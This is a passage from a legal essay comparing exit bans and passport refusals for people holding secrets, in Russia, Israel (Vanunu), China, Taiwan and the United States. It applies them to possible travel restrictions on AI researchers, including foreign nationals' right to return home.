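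The action plan described a more individual system. Under guidelines from 2012, officials were to consider the purpose of a trip, the risks at the destination, and humanitarian reasons such as the death of a close relative. A review commission had granted 40 of the 116 petitions it received in 2018, up from 29 of 104 the year before. Russia also reported refusing only about 0.02% of passports on secrecy grounds. It issued over five million passports that year, which suggests roughly a thousand refusals. But that number leaves out people who did not bother to apply and people whose employers already held their passports. The *Berkovich* applicants had put the number affected at hundreds of thousands. The plan described work on changing the law as "still ongoing".

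Russia then tightened the law in December 2019, when President Putin signed a bill adding dismissed FSB officers to the people barred from foreign travel (The Moscow Times, 2019). Until then, former officers had faced restrictions only if they had had access to state secrets. In March 2020 the Court asked Russia to respond to a new complaint, *Baranov v. Russia* (2020), from a former FSB officer who could not leave until 2021 because of information he had seen in 2016. Russia's Supreme Court had rejected his case more than a year after the *Berkovich* judgment.

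Russia ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a party to the Convention on 16 September. The Council of Europe's *Execution of the European Court of Human Rights' Judgments* does not include the travel ban on secret-holders among the Russian human rights problems that the Committee of Ministers had considered solved by then. Russians can no longer bring complaints to the Court about new bans, but Russia is still bound by Article 12 of the ICCPR.

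Russia has since made the system harsher. In July 2022 it made leaving the country in breach of a secrecy ban a crime. According to a notice from Galichsky District, a local government north-east of Moscow, even a short coach tour to neighbouring Belarus counts. Since December 2023, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports, people under an exit ban have had to hand in their passports within five days, or the state invalidates the passports.

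A broader reform took effect in February 2024. Meduza's *State Duma considers banning Russians with access to state secrets from travel* (2023) reported that the bill would also deny security clearances to people with bank accounts or property abroad. A travel ban can still last up to five years, or ten with a commission's approval. But according to *Changes to the Federal Law "On the Procedure for Entry and Exit"*, a summary by the consultancy Konsu Group, the ban no longer depends on a clause in the employment contract, so an official can impose one without the secret-holder's agreement. Russia had told the Court for years that secret-holders agreed to their restrictions.

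The reform added some protection for families. The Novosibirsk prosecutor's office explains that people under a ban may leave the country temporarily for reasons such as a close relative's death or urgent medical treatment. Boldyrev might have been able to attend his mother's funeral under this rule, but perhaps not to visit her during her years of illness.

Secret-holders who are still free to travel must inform the FSB and the foreign intelligence service before they go abroad. A decree of May 2024 set the notice period at 30 days, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB one month* (2024). This is milder than an exit ban, but it prevents urgent travel, such as a visit to a father who has just had a stroke, unless officials make an exception.

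Restrictions have also spread to people the statute does not cover. The Moscow Times' *Russian officials face almost total foreign travel ban* (2023) found that state bodies were stopping officials from travelling abroad with no apparent basis in law, and that Kremlin staff could not leave the country at all. The Kremlin's spokesman had denied in February 2023 that any such ban existed. A year later he acknowledged that some departments did not let their employees leave (The Moscow Times, *Russian officials face restrictions on foreign trips, Kremlin confirms*, 2024).

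The 2024 reform covers defence lawyers who see secret material in their clients' cases. According to The New Times' *Lawyers working on cases involving state secrets have been restricted from leaving* (2025), the legal aid group First Department knew of more than 200 people who had faced the travel ban since October 2024. The lawyer Evgeny Smirnov said the FSB was using the bans to pressure lawyers not to interfere with its investigations. He also argued that the Constitutional Court had already held that a non-disclosure agreement was enough for lawyers.

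Russia is also restoring some control over scientists' contact with foreigners. Charter 97's *Putin Banned Russian Scientists From Contacting Foreigners Without FSB Control* describes a law, in force since September 2025, that lets the FSB monitor research institutions' cooperation with foreign partners. The law's section on joint projects requires state-funded institutes to register certain research with foreign participants in a central database, but it does not ban all contact, despite the article's headline. These controls are much less extensive than the Soviet system Bartik worked under, but they restore part of the supervision that the Court considered necessary for a travel ban to keep secrets in the country.

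## An individually justified exit ban: Israel's restrictions on Mordechai Vanunu

Russia lost at the European Court of Human Rights partly because no official had examined what each secret-holder knew or meant to do with that knowledge. Israel did examine this for Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician whom it has barred from leaving the country since 2004. Its Supreme Court has upheld the exit ban many times.

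Vanunu started work in 1976 at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. During night shifts in his last two years, he entered departments that were closed to him and photographed documents. He resigned in 1985, and in September 1986 he gave The Sunday Times in London his photographs and an account of the plant. Hall (2026) writes in *40 years later*, on the blog of a medical movement against nuclear weapons, that this information suggested Israel had enough plutonium for up to 150 nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Shortly before the story appeared, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court in Jerusalem convicted him in 1988 of aiding the enemy and of collecting and passing on secrets. He served nearly all of an 18-year sentence, including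 11 years in solitary confinement.

### The orders of April 2004

As his release approached, the security agencies warned that Vanunu still knew unpublished secrets and meant to reveal them. The government considered administrative detention, which is imprisonment without trial, but decided that this would be too severe after so long a sentence. Instead it issued two orders on 19 April 2004, two days before he left prison. The interior minister barred him from leaving Israel for twelve months, and the head of the army's Home Front Command restricted him inside the country for six months. Vanunu had to tell the police before he moved house or spent a night elsewhere. Without permission, he could not go within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing, enter a foreign embassy or communicate with foreigners by any means. He could not use internet chatrooms at all.

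Both orders relied on emergency law from the 1940s. The army used the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, which Britain issued in 1945 when it governed Palestine and which Israel kept at independence. Human Rights Watch (2004) pointed out that the same regulations allow military trials of civilians and the demolition of houses. The interior minister used a 1948 regulation that lets him stop anyone from leaving if there is "reason to suspect" that their exit might endanger state security. This threshold is low, and the wording could cover almost anyone with a security clearance, although General Comment 27 calls for precise criteria.

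### The Supreme Court's judgment

Vanunu and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to cancel the orders and strike down the regulations. In July 2004, three judges unanimously refused (Israel's Supreme Court, 2004, HCJ 5211/04). Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty, which has constitutional force, guarantees everyone the freedom to leave the country, but it also preserves older laws, so the judges left the regulations in place. However, they held that officials must apply the regulations in light of the Basic Law, and they set a two-part test for each order. Applying the regulation to the person must serve the regulation's purpose, and the harm to that person must be proportionate. The judges looked for a "substantial risk" to security, a stricter standard than the regulation's own wording.

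To show such a risk, the state had to prove that Vanunu wanted to reveal more and that he had more to reveal. It relied mainly on his letters from prison to prove his intentions. In 1998 he wrote that once he was free, "I will publish all the secrets and information I have about Israel's nuclear weapons". In 2000 he said he was willing to work for foreign spy agencies, and in 2003 he mentioned a price of a million dollars for an exclusive interview.

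Shortly before Vanunu's release, officials searched his cell and found notebooks that showed what he still knew. In them he had reconstructed the plant's buildings, equipment and processes from memory, with scores of detailed diagrams. His lawyers said he had done this to keep his mind active in isolation. The judges did not believe them, partly because he had translated the Hebrew text into English. Vanunu called the contents "basic information with no importance for Israel's security", according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

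The judges spent much less time on proportionality. In a single sentence, they rejected a milder travel restriction, reasoning that Israel could not control what Vanunu did once he was abroad. They did not consider whether, for example, a large financial bond might have kept him quiet. They counted the order's twelve-month limit in its favour, but acknowledged that the minister could issue another order.

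Vanunu's lawyers also argued that the restrictions inside Israel would not work. The Court largely agreed, calling them "not very efficient" and conceding that it could not guarantee that they would achieve their purpose. But it said they were weak because the general had chosen to soften them, and concluded that Vanunu had no reason to complain. This is a poor answer under the limitation test, because even a mild restriction has to achieve something. The judges also gave a stronger answer, which was that the restrictions would make it somewhat easier for the police to notice if he tried to flee or pass on secrets.

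The exit ban has a similar gap. Vanunu could talk freely to Israelis, and nothing physically prevented him from describing a diagram over the phone to someone in London. Under the European Court's reasoning in the Russian cases, that would count heavily against the ban. But Israel can arrest him if he reveals a secret at home, and it would probably struggle to get him back from a country that regarded him as a whistleblower. On this view, the ban protects the secret by keeping him within reach of the police. His lawyer Avigdor Feldman argued against the ban in 2013, saying that Vanunu could have revealed secrets remotely for years and had chosen not to. His silence is consistent with both arguments, since he may have feared arrest or had nothing left to tell.

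### Evidence that Vanunu could not see

Vanunu and his lawyers could examine the notebooks and were present when the Court discussed why he had written them, but not when it discussed how much of the content was still secret. On that question, the judges read confidential expert opinions and then questioned the experts behind closed doors. The lawyers saw only the unclassified parts of the opinions. The experts concluded that the notebooks contained secret information that nobody had ever published. According to the judgment, this matched what Vanunu had told his interrogators before his trial.

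Vanunu's lawyers had consented to the closed session, and the judges did more than accept a written assurance from the security services. But the two sides never properly argued the most important factual dispute. The physicist Frank Barnaby, who had questioned Vanunu for The Sunday Times in 1986, stated in writing that he had obtained everything Vanunu knew. The state's experts disputed this in the closed session, which neither Barnaby nor Vanunu's lawyers could attend. A security-cleared physicist acting for Vanunu could have gone through the notebooks page by page and told the judges which diagrams were already in print. Britain's special advocates, who are lawyers, would need similar technical help in an AI case.

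Later petitions raised the same problem. In December 2013 the state again presented expert reports in a closed part of the hearing, according to Bob, in *High Court*. Chief Justice Asher Grunis afterwards wrote only that the evidence suggested there was "still additional privileged information", as Israel Hayom's *High Court affirms restrictions on nuclear spy Mordechai Vanunu* reported. Neither Vanunu nor the public can tell from this whether disclosing the information would be dangerous or only embarrassing.

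### How a twelve-month order lasted 22 years

The interior minister, Ophir Pines-Paz, first renewed the restrictions just before midnight on 18 April 2005, the day before a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, was due to discuss them. The new order ran for twelve months. Committee members asked the state's lawyer, Shai Nitzan, when the restrictions would end (Knesset Constitution, Law and Justice Committee, 2005). Etti Livni asked how many years they would last if Vanunu always wanted to harm the state and always had information. Nitzan replied that much depended on Vanunu's behaviour, and that full obedience would probably have counted in his favour. Nitzan also read out a letter in which the minister denied that the order would go on for ever and promised not to renew it once he was convinced that the danger had passed.

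Zehava Gal-On objected that the information would stay in Vanunu's head however well he behaved. Nitzan answered that this had also been true of Marcus Klingberg, a scientist who had spied for the Soviet Union. Israel eventually let Klingberg leave because prosecutors and a court considered the risk low. On this account, the decision depends on what the person intends to do, and a secret in someone's memory is not enough to keep them in the country. Livni pointed out that the state would not have known about Vanunu's plans if he had kept quiet about them. Under this approach, a cautious leaker might therefore get out sooner than an honest one.

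Soon after his release, Vanunu asked to meet six foreigners, and the authorities approved about four of them. He then stopped asking for permission and gave interviews to foreign journalists in breach of the order. The state charged him with 21 breaches of the order but not with revealing secrets. Nitzan said that some of what Vanunu had told interviewers was already public in 1986, and that a more serious charge might have drawn attention to particular details.

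Amnesty International's *Israel* (2010) reports that a court convicted him in April 2007 and sentenced him to six months, which an appeal court halved. Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010) reported that his meetings had included journalists and his Norwegian girlfriend, and that he turned down community service because he feared being assaulted. He went back to prison in May 2010 and spent 11 weeks in solitary confinement. The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* reports two further jail terms, but Hall and Amnesty International describe only this one.

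His breaches of one order then became evidence for the next. According to DefenceTalk, the judges who rejected one of his appeals said he had repeatedly proved that he "can not be trusted". His fifth petition failed in 2010. In 2013 the judges advised him that he might do better if he observed the restrictions carefully for a while. The next year they refused to let him travel to London, where 54 members of Parliament had invited him to speak.

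The state made one concession on contact with foreigners. According to +972 Magazine's *High Court*, the judges approved a rule that let Vanunu talk to a foreigner without permission if the conversation was unplanned, took place face to face in a public space and lasted no more than 30 minutes. He could not talk to the same person twice. His lawyer, Michael Sfard, objected that Vanunu lived in East Jerusalem, which was full of foreigners, and could not know the nationality of everyone he met. Vanunu announced that he would not use the concession.

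In 2015 Vanunu married Kristin Joachimsen, a theology professor, and two years later Norway offered to let him live with her in Oslo. In December 2019 the Supreme Court rejected another petition. The judges believed that he still had dangerous secrets and was almost certain to publish them, though they urged the state to look for ways to ease his conditions. Hall's history mentions no later ruling. In July 2024 Vanunu posted that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year, and in September 2026 he still could not leave. By then he had spent more than 22 years under the orders, compared with about 17 and a half in prison.

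At each renewal, an official could have ended the ban and had to decide much the same question, whether it would be dangerous to let Vanunu leave that year. Another year's delay can look proportionate to a serious risk each time, even when the total would not. In 2014 the judges noted that much time had passed, but Vanunu gained only the half-hour conversations as a result. To assess the full burden, a court would have to weigh all the years he had already spent under the orders and demand stronger evidence at each renewal. Russia's law treated secret-holders as a group but capped even an extended ban at ten years, so in that respect they were better off than Vanunu, who was assessed individually.

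### Prevention or punishment

Israel says that the orders are meant to prevent future harm, not to punish Vanunu for what he did in 1986. His supporters see them as a second sentence. Michael Ellman of the International Federation for Human Rights told the Knesset committee that the distinction was sophistry, and cited Article 14(7) of the ICCPR, which forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence. He also suggested that Vanunu had written some of the threatening letters out of bitterness after years of isolation. Human Rights Watch accepted that Vanunu might still have a duty of secrecy, but argued that the state should prosecute him if he broke it. Prosecution would not serve Israel's stated aim of prevention, because it would come after the secret was out.

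One can test the two descriptions by imagining someone with the same notebooks and letters who had never been in prison. If Israel would have stopped that person from leaving too, prevention is a plausible description of the first order. The events of September 2015 are harder to explain as prevention. The authorities put Vanunu under house arrest for a week over an interview with Israel's Channel 2, which his lawyers said a military censor had approved. If so, the broadcast contained no secret that the censor recognised. But Amnesty International (2016) noted that the police also asked for the unedited footage, so they may have suspected that he had said more in the parts that were not broadcast.

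The other argument is that Vanunu's information is out of date. He left Dimona in 1985, and by 2015 Amnesty International was calling what he knew "way past its sell-by date". That is plausible for much of it, but some old information could still be sensitive. A building's layout may stay the same for forty years, and a process that is old in Israel could be new to a country starting a weapons programme. The state says its experts have checked, but nobody outside the closed hearings can test their conclusion.

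### When an AI researcher's knowledge goes stale

A departing researcher still remembers what she learned after she returns her laptop and loses access to the code. A court reviewing an exit ban on her would therefore need a way to decide when that knowledge no longer mattered.

For a method she could write down, the judges could ask whether anyone has published it or whether another laboratory has reached the same result without it. Independent experts can check both. Asking whether her former employer still uses the method would be less useful, since companies keep using many techniques that everyone knows. The court should also appoint its own expert, because the government wants the ban and her former employer may want to keep her away from competitors.

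The field's rapid progress would often help her by making her knowledge out of date. If openly available methods improved at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then within about two years they would match a secret that made training nine times more efficient. A twelve-month ban might then be reasonable, and a fourth renewal very hard to defend. But if governments agreed to halt research and the halt worked, public methods would stop catching up, and what she knew when the agreement took effect could stay valuable for as long as it lasted. An exit ban tied to the value of her knowledge might then continue indefinitely.

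It is even harder to tell whether tacit knowledge is out of date, because there is no document to compare with the published literature. An expert could ask how long ago the researcher last led a large training run and how much the hardware and methods have changed since. That would give the court a rough estimate at best, and the government could always argue that good judgment lasts. A legislature could avoid the problem by setting a maximum length for any ban, after which the researcher could leave even if she still knew something useful.

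## Exit permission and passport refusal in China, Taiwan and the United States

China now restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers. A published regulation covers part of the system, but most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from anonymous sources.

### China's controls since 2025

The first reports described official advice against travelling to the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities were giving this advice to leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and afterwards tell the authorities what they had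 done and whom they had met. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* attributed the warnings to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and noted that there was no official ban.

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's R1 model made it famous, three people familiar with the company told The Information that its executives had barred some of the staff who develop its models from travelling abroad freely. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports*, the parent company, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* added that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from management or the government, or how many of about 130 employees it affected. Who gave the order matters less in human rights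 law, because General Comment 27 requires a state to protect freedom of movement from private interference too. A government therefore cannot disclaim responsibility on the ground that an employer holds the passports.

The clearest exit ban on AI founders involves Manus, a company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, cites reports that China barred the chief executive from leaving in March 2026, while officials were examining the company's sale to Meta. In April the government demanded that Meta undo the $2 billion purchase. Nusca (2026) writes that the government also stopped the co-founders from leaving.

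By May the restrictions seemed to cover a whole group of AI workers at private firms. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad if the state considered them strategically important. The sources were again anonymous, and *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. China had long held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. The extension to private firms was new, according to Nusca, and it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role.

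Two official measures followed in the summer. The first, State Council Order 837, took effect on 1 July and set up supervision of Chinese investment abroad (Reed Smith, *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*, 2026). The order can affect engineers because a company may invest abroad by moving them there. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies that want to relocate a core technical team to check the outbound investment rules as well as the export controls. They also ask whether a conversation or remote access to a system could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

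The second was Order 841, on leaving and entering the country. The government's announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), said only that it "refines restrictive measures". Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other national departments to stop a citizen from leaving if the person has violated rules on export control or the technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article states no length for this ban, though it also allows exit bans of six months to three years for people who have committed border offences or endangered national security while abroad.

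Order 841 took effect on 15 September. A few days earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China had tried to reassure the public that the rules were aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). On 28 September Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the spouses and children of some executives in AI and semiconductors now also needed approval for even a short trip abroad, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). It was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone under restriction. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), citing the same Bloomberg story, reported that Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time.

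### China's controls under the limitation test

China has not ratified the ICCPR, so the limitation test does not bind it directly, though others can use the test to judge these controls. The published exit ban comes closer to meeting the test than the reported approval rule does.

Order 841 gives the ban a published legal basis, but its scope is less certain. CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear basis for banning anyone who may threaten national security, whether or not they have broken a trade rule. Song and Guan read it as requiring both a violation and a possible danger, so officials may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. The wording on technology supports this narrower reading. But the older Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets national departments stop people whom they consider a possible danger to national security, so the narrower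 reading may give researchers little protection in practice.

The approval requirement is much harder to trace to any law. Song and Guan find that Order 841 creates no new system of exit approval. They also distinguish an employer's internal approval from a formal exit ban, which exists only when a competent authority has imposed it and notified border officials. On that account, an Alibaba engineer who flew to Vancouver without asking her employer might face trouble at work, but border officials would have no grounds to stop her. She could not attempt the trip, however, if the company held her passport. A rule that people learn about from a phone call or a manager fails the first step, because they cannot check whom it covers or what it forbids.

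The aim is also doubtful in part, because "industrial security" could include keeping a market lead over American companies, which is not national security as the Siracusa Principles define it. DeepSeek gives away the trained weights of its best-known models, so a travel rule for its staff can protect only what the company has not released, such as failed experiments, plans and tacit knowledge.

China has a better argument on suitability than Russia had in Strasbourg, because it censors the internet and supervises foreign contacts far more closely than Russia did in 2006. Its argument on necessity is weaker because in 2025 it had travellers report a trip beforehand and describe it afterwards. That intrudes much less than requiring permission, and the government has not publicly explained why it stopped being enough. In the Manus case, the authorities had a more direct remedy, cancelling the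 sale, and used it.

The restrictions on families are the hardest to defend. Suppose that a chip executive's 16-year-old daughter, who knows nothing about chip design, wants to go on a two-week school trip to Sydney. The rule probably works because a parent whose child is at home has a reason to come back, though officials might argue that families often move abroad in stages and that her trip could be the first. Stopping her for that first reason would mean restricting one person in order to control another, which no assessment of the daughter herself could justify.

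As a safeguard, Article 6 of Order 841 requires the authority to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. But the authority may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security, which is likely to be the stated ground for a ban in almost any AI case. A researcher might then learn of the ban at passport control and would have no stated reasons to dispute in an appeal.

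### Taiwan's permission rules

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Western countries should respond with better funding and carefully designed research safeguards rather than copy China's coercive controls. Yet Taiwan, an open society with competitive elections and independent courts, has required exit permission for years. It has two sets of rules for people with sensitive knowledge.

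Under Article 26 of Taiwan's Classified National Security Information Protection Act, officials who classify national secrets or handle them in their work need approval from the head of their agency for every trip abroad, to any destination. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the job or hand over the material, with approval then coming from the head of their former agency where they have left. The agency can extend that period, in most cases only once and by no more than three years. Applicants must submit their itinerary, planned activities and the names of the people they plan to meet 20 days before departure. The agency must consider how much they know and how well they have kept secrets, and answer within ten days. Leaving without approval, or going somewhere the approval did not cover, can bring up to two years in prison.

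Taiwan's best-known refusal involved former president Ma Ying-jeou. In June 2016, less than a month after leaving office, he asked to spend a day in Hong Kong to speak at a journalism awards ceremony. The office of his successor, Tsai Ing-wen, refused, citing how recently he had handled secrets and the difficulty of protecting them in Hong Kong. Ma gave the speech by video, so the refusal did not limit what he could tell an audience, but it did prevent him from spending an unsupervised day within reach of Chinese intelligence. He was able to travel to Malaysia that November, which suggests that the destination weighed heavily in the decision.

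The second set of rules is closer to AI work. In 2022 Taiwan amended its law on relations with mainland China to cover people who work on "national core key technologies" with government money. The government's list includes the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres and below, and the rule generally applies where the state has paid for at least half of the project. They need approval to enter mainland China during the work and for three years afterwards. A committee from the interior ministry, the security services and other bodies decides, and anyone who goes without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (very roughly US$60,000 to US$300,000). The rule does not cover an engineer whose company pays for all of her research, even if her knowledge is more valuable.

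The United Nations treats Beijing as the only government of China and will not accept Taiwan's ratification of the ICCPR or the ICESCR, so in 2009 Taiwan's parliament passed a statute giving both covenants the force of domestic law. The statute requires officials to take account of the Human Rights Committee's interpretations. This makes the Committee's General Comment 27 relevant in Taiwanese courts, including its objection to exit bans on people who hold state secrets.

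Taiwan asks them to apply, considers the particular trip and often agrees, whereas Russia refuses. But having to apply before each holiday still makes freedom to travel the exception rather than the norm. The rule on core technology is easier to justify because it restricts travel only to China, whose government claims Taiwan's territory and threatens to take it by force. That is almost exactly what the Siracusa Principles mean by a threat to national security.

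Because the UN committees cannot examine Taiwan, its government invites independent foreign experts to Taipei to review how it applies the covenants. The experts held reviews in 2013, 2017 and 2022. Their recommendations have some influence but are only advisory. In 2013 they urged an immediate halt to executions, but Taiwan executed six people within two months. The courts would help a secret-holder more, because they can cancel an agency's refusal of permission to leave. In 2001 Taiwan's Constitutional Court held, in Interpretation No. 558, that limits on leaving and entering must be set by statute and be proportionate. It struck down a rule that required even residents returning home to get permission.

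### Passport refusals in the United States

The United States has no general system of exit permission, but its citizens usually need a valid passport to leave legally, so refusing one works much like an exit ban. Separate immigration orders applied to foreigners, including the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in the 1950s. In January 1952 the chemist Linus Pauling applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins, where his own theories were a main subject. The State Department refused, saying the trip would not be in the country's best interests, and he missed the meeting. Pauling had campaigned for peace and against loyalty tests, and officials suspected him of communism, which he denied under oath. The department let him go to Europe that summer, turned him down again for later trips, and gave him a passport in November 1954, after he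 won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and needed to collect it in Stockholm.

Four Supreme Court judgments then settled much of what the government may do.

*Kent v. Dulles* (1958) concerned the painter Rockwell Kent, who wanted to visit England and attend a peace conference in Helsinki. The State Department demanded a sworn statement about whether he had ever been a communist, and he refused. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to withhold passports because of a citizen's beliefs or associations. The majority did not decide whether Congress could grant that power.

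A 1950 US law made it a crime to apply for or use a passport while belonging to a communist organisation that was under a registration order. The Supreme Court struck this down by six votes to three in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964). It found that the law covered every member, including those who didn't know the organisation's aims, and every trip, even a visit to a relative, when Congress could protect security by less drastic means. A narrower law might survive, but a statute that denied passports to everyone credited on a frontier AI model would be too broad in the same way.

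In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Court held, again by six to three, that the Passport Act of 1926 allowed the State Department to restrict where citizens travelled. Louis Zemel had wanted to visit Cuba as a tourist, and the department had refused to validate his passport for the island. The Court distinguished the case from Kent's because the restriction came from foreign policy and applied to all citizens alike. Congress narrowed this power in 1978, and the government can now restrict passports for a country only if the United States is at war with it, armed hostilities are under way there, or travellers face imminent danger to their health or safety. A President who wanted to keep AI researchers out of a peaceful rival state could not easily use this power without a new law.

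The judgment most useful to such a President is *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and helped to identify many of them. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation covering activities abroad likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The Court upheld the regulation by seven votes to two. Congress had not expressly approved it, but the majority inferred consent because Congress had known of the executive's policy and left it in place. The majority also held that the government could revoke the passport without a prior hearing if it gave reasons and offered a prompt hearing afterwards. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that *Kent* required an established practice of refusing passports and that a policy officials had merely announced was not enough.

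The regulation is still in force. The State Department could use it against a researcher who had agreed to build a dangerous system for a hostile government, because it would be relying on her plans and not just on what she knows. It would be much harder to apply to a researcher who only wanted to go on holiday. Agee's case was the reverse of an exit ban, because he was already abroad and losing his passport put pressure on him to come home. In 1991 Congress barred the State Department from refusing a passport because of speech, beliefs or membership that the First Amendment would protect inside the country, so a refusal like Pauling's would now be unlawful.

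The US government has milder rules for people with current access to secrets. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, people with a security clearance must report private foreign travel in advance, with an itinerary, and in principle get their agency's approval. They can report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico after they return. People who ignore the rule may lose their clearance and therefore their job, but the directive doesn't give border officers the power to stop them, and the duty to report generally ends when their access does. AI company employees without a clearance don't have to report their travel under the directive.

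### Differences that matter for AI researchers

| | China | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who broke technology trade rules; reportedly also leading AI staff and some relatives | People who handled state secrets; people in state-funded core technology, for trips to mainland China | Citizens whose activities abroad threaten serious damage; clearance holders must report travel |
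| Is the rule published? | The exit ban is; the reported approval rule is not | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides | National departments; unnamed "relevant authorities" for approval | The person's agency; a joint committee for core technology | The State Department; the agency, for clearance holders |
| How long | No fixed limit for technology violations; unknown for approval | During the work and three years after, with extensions for state secrets | As long as the grounds last; reporting ends with access |
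| Can a court overturn it? | In principle, but the state may withhold notice and reasons | Yes | Yes, though judges defer heavily on security |

Taiwan's rules cover everyone in a category, so they affect many more people than American passport refusals do. However, a person can read the rules before taking the job and work out when the restriction will end, while an American refusal has no fixed end. Neither country restricts a person's children because of what the parent knows.

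The remedies in the last row of the table may come too late to help a traveller. Kent won his case in 1958, about three years after the refusal and long after the conference had ended. No ordinary appeal could have finished before Ma's one-evening ceremony in Hong Kong. Taiwan's ten-day limit on the agency's decision helps, because an applicant who hears early still has some time to go to court. For a researcher invited abroad next month, much would depend on whether a judge could hear the case within days and order the government to let her travel.

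## Foreign researchers: the right to go home and discrimination by nationality

The exit controls in China and Taiwan restrict each government's own citizens. If the United States or Britain stopped AI researchers from leaving, the ban would also cover many foreigners, who are often going home when they leave.

### How many researchers are foreign

The leading AI companies don't publish how many foreign nationals they employ. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That overstates the share of foreign nationals, since it includes people who have become American citizens. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's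 Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 were immigrants, and that seven of them were born in China.

Google DeepMind publishes no breakdown by nationality either. The nearest British figures cover universities, where roughly a third of academic staff are foreign nationals. Scher and colleagues estimate that 5,000 technical staff work at the top AI companies. If the same share of them were foreign nationals, that would be about 1,700 people.

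Most foreign researchers are not trying to leave their host country permanently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed a group of Chinese AI researchers at American institutions and found that 87 of them, the vast majority, still worked for American institutions six years later. An exit ban would therefore mostly disrupt trips to see parents or attend weddings and conferences.

### The right to enter one's own country

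Suppose American officials stop an Indian researcher at San Francisco airport from flying home to Bengaluru. This restricts her right to leave under Article 12(2) of the ICCPR, which a state may do if it meets the limitation test. It also keeps her from entering India, and Article 12(4) forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of the right to enter their own country. That paragraph lists no permitted aims, such as national security, for restricting the right. The UN Human Rights Committee says in General Comment 27 that there are "few, if any, circumstances" in which denying it could be reasonable. If Article 12(4) binds the United States in her case, stopping her is almost impossible to defend.

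The general comment does not settle whether the host state also owes her this duty. One view is that only the home state, here India, does. Article 12(2) already regulates what the host state may do, and the comment's examples, such as stripping people of their nationality, are mostly things governments do to their own people. If host states had the same near-absolute duty, they could hardly ever use the national security exception against a foreigner who wanted to go home.

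The opposing view starts from the wording of Article 12(4), which says that "no one" may be arbitrarily deprived of the right but does not say by whom. The Committee applies the ban on arbitrariness to "all State action", and has held that the right to leave imposes duties on both the state of residence and the state of nationality. On this view, a host state could still keep a foreign defendant for trial, because that would not be arbitrary.

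The first view is probably stronger. Protocol No. 4 supports it by guaranteeing people entry to their state of nationality, which only that state can grant. On this view, a Chinese researcher held in California has a weaker position than an Indian one, because China has not ratified the ICCPR and the United States would owe her only the right to leave.

Even so, a court deciding whether an exit ban was proportionate would have to consider that it keeps a foreign researcher from her home country. A citizen under an exit ban is at least allowed to live and work where she is. A researcher on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If she resigned and then faced an exit ban, she could lose her right to stay while the ban still prevented her from leaving.

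For some researchers, "own country" could also mean the host state. General Comment 27 gives the phrase a broader meaning than nationality, one that could include long-term residents. In *Nystrom v. Australia* (2011), the Committee found that Australia had violated Article 12(4) by deporting to Sweden a man who had lived in Australia since he was 27 days old. Someone who arrived for a doctorate five years ago would struggle to make that argument. Many Chinese researchers in the United States say they are wary of travelling because officials might not let them back in, and this already keeps some of them from visiting home.

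### Qian Xuesen

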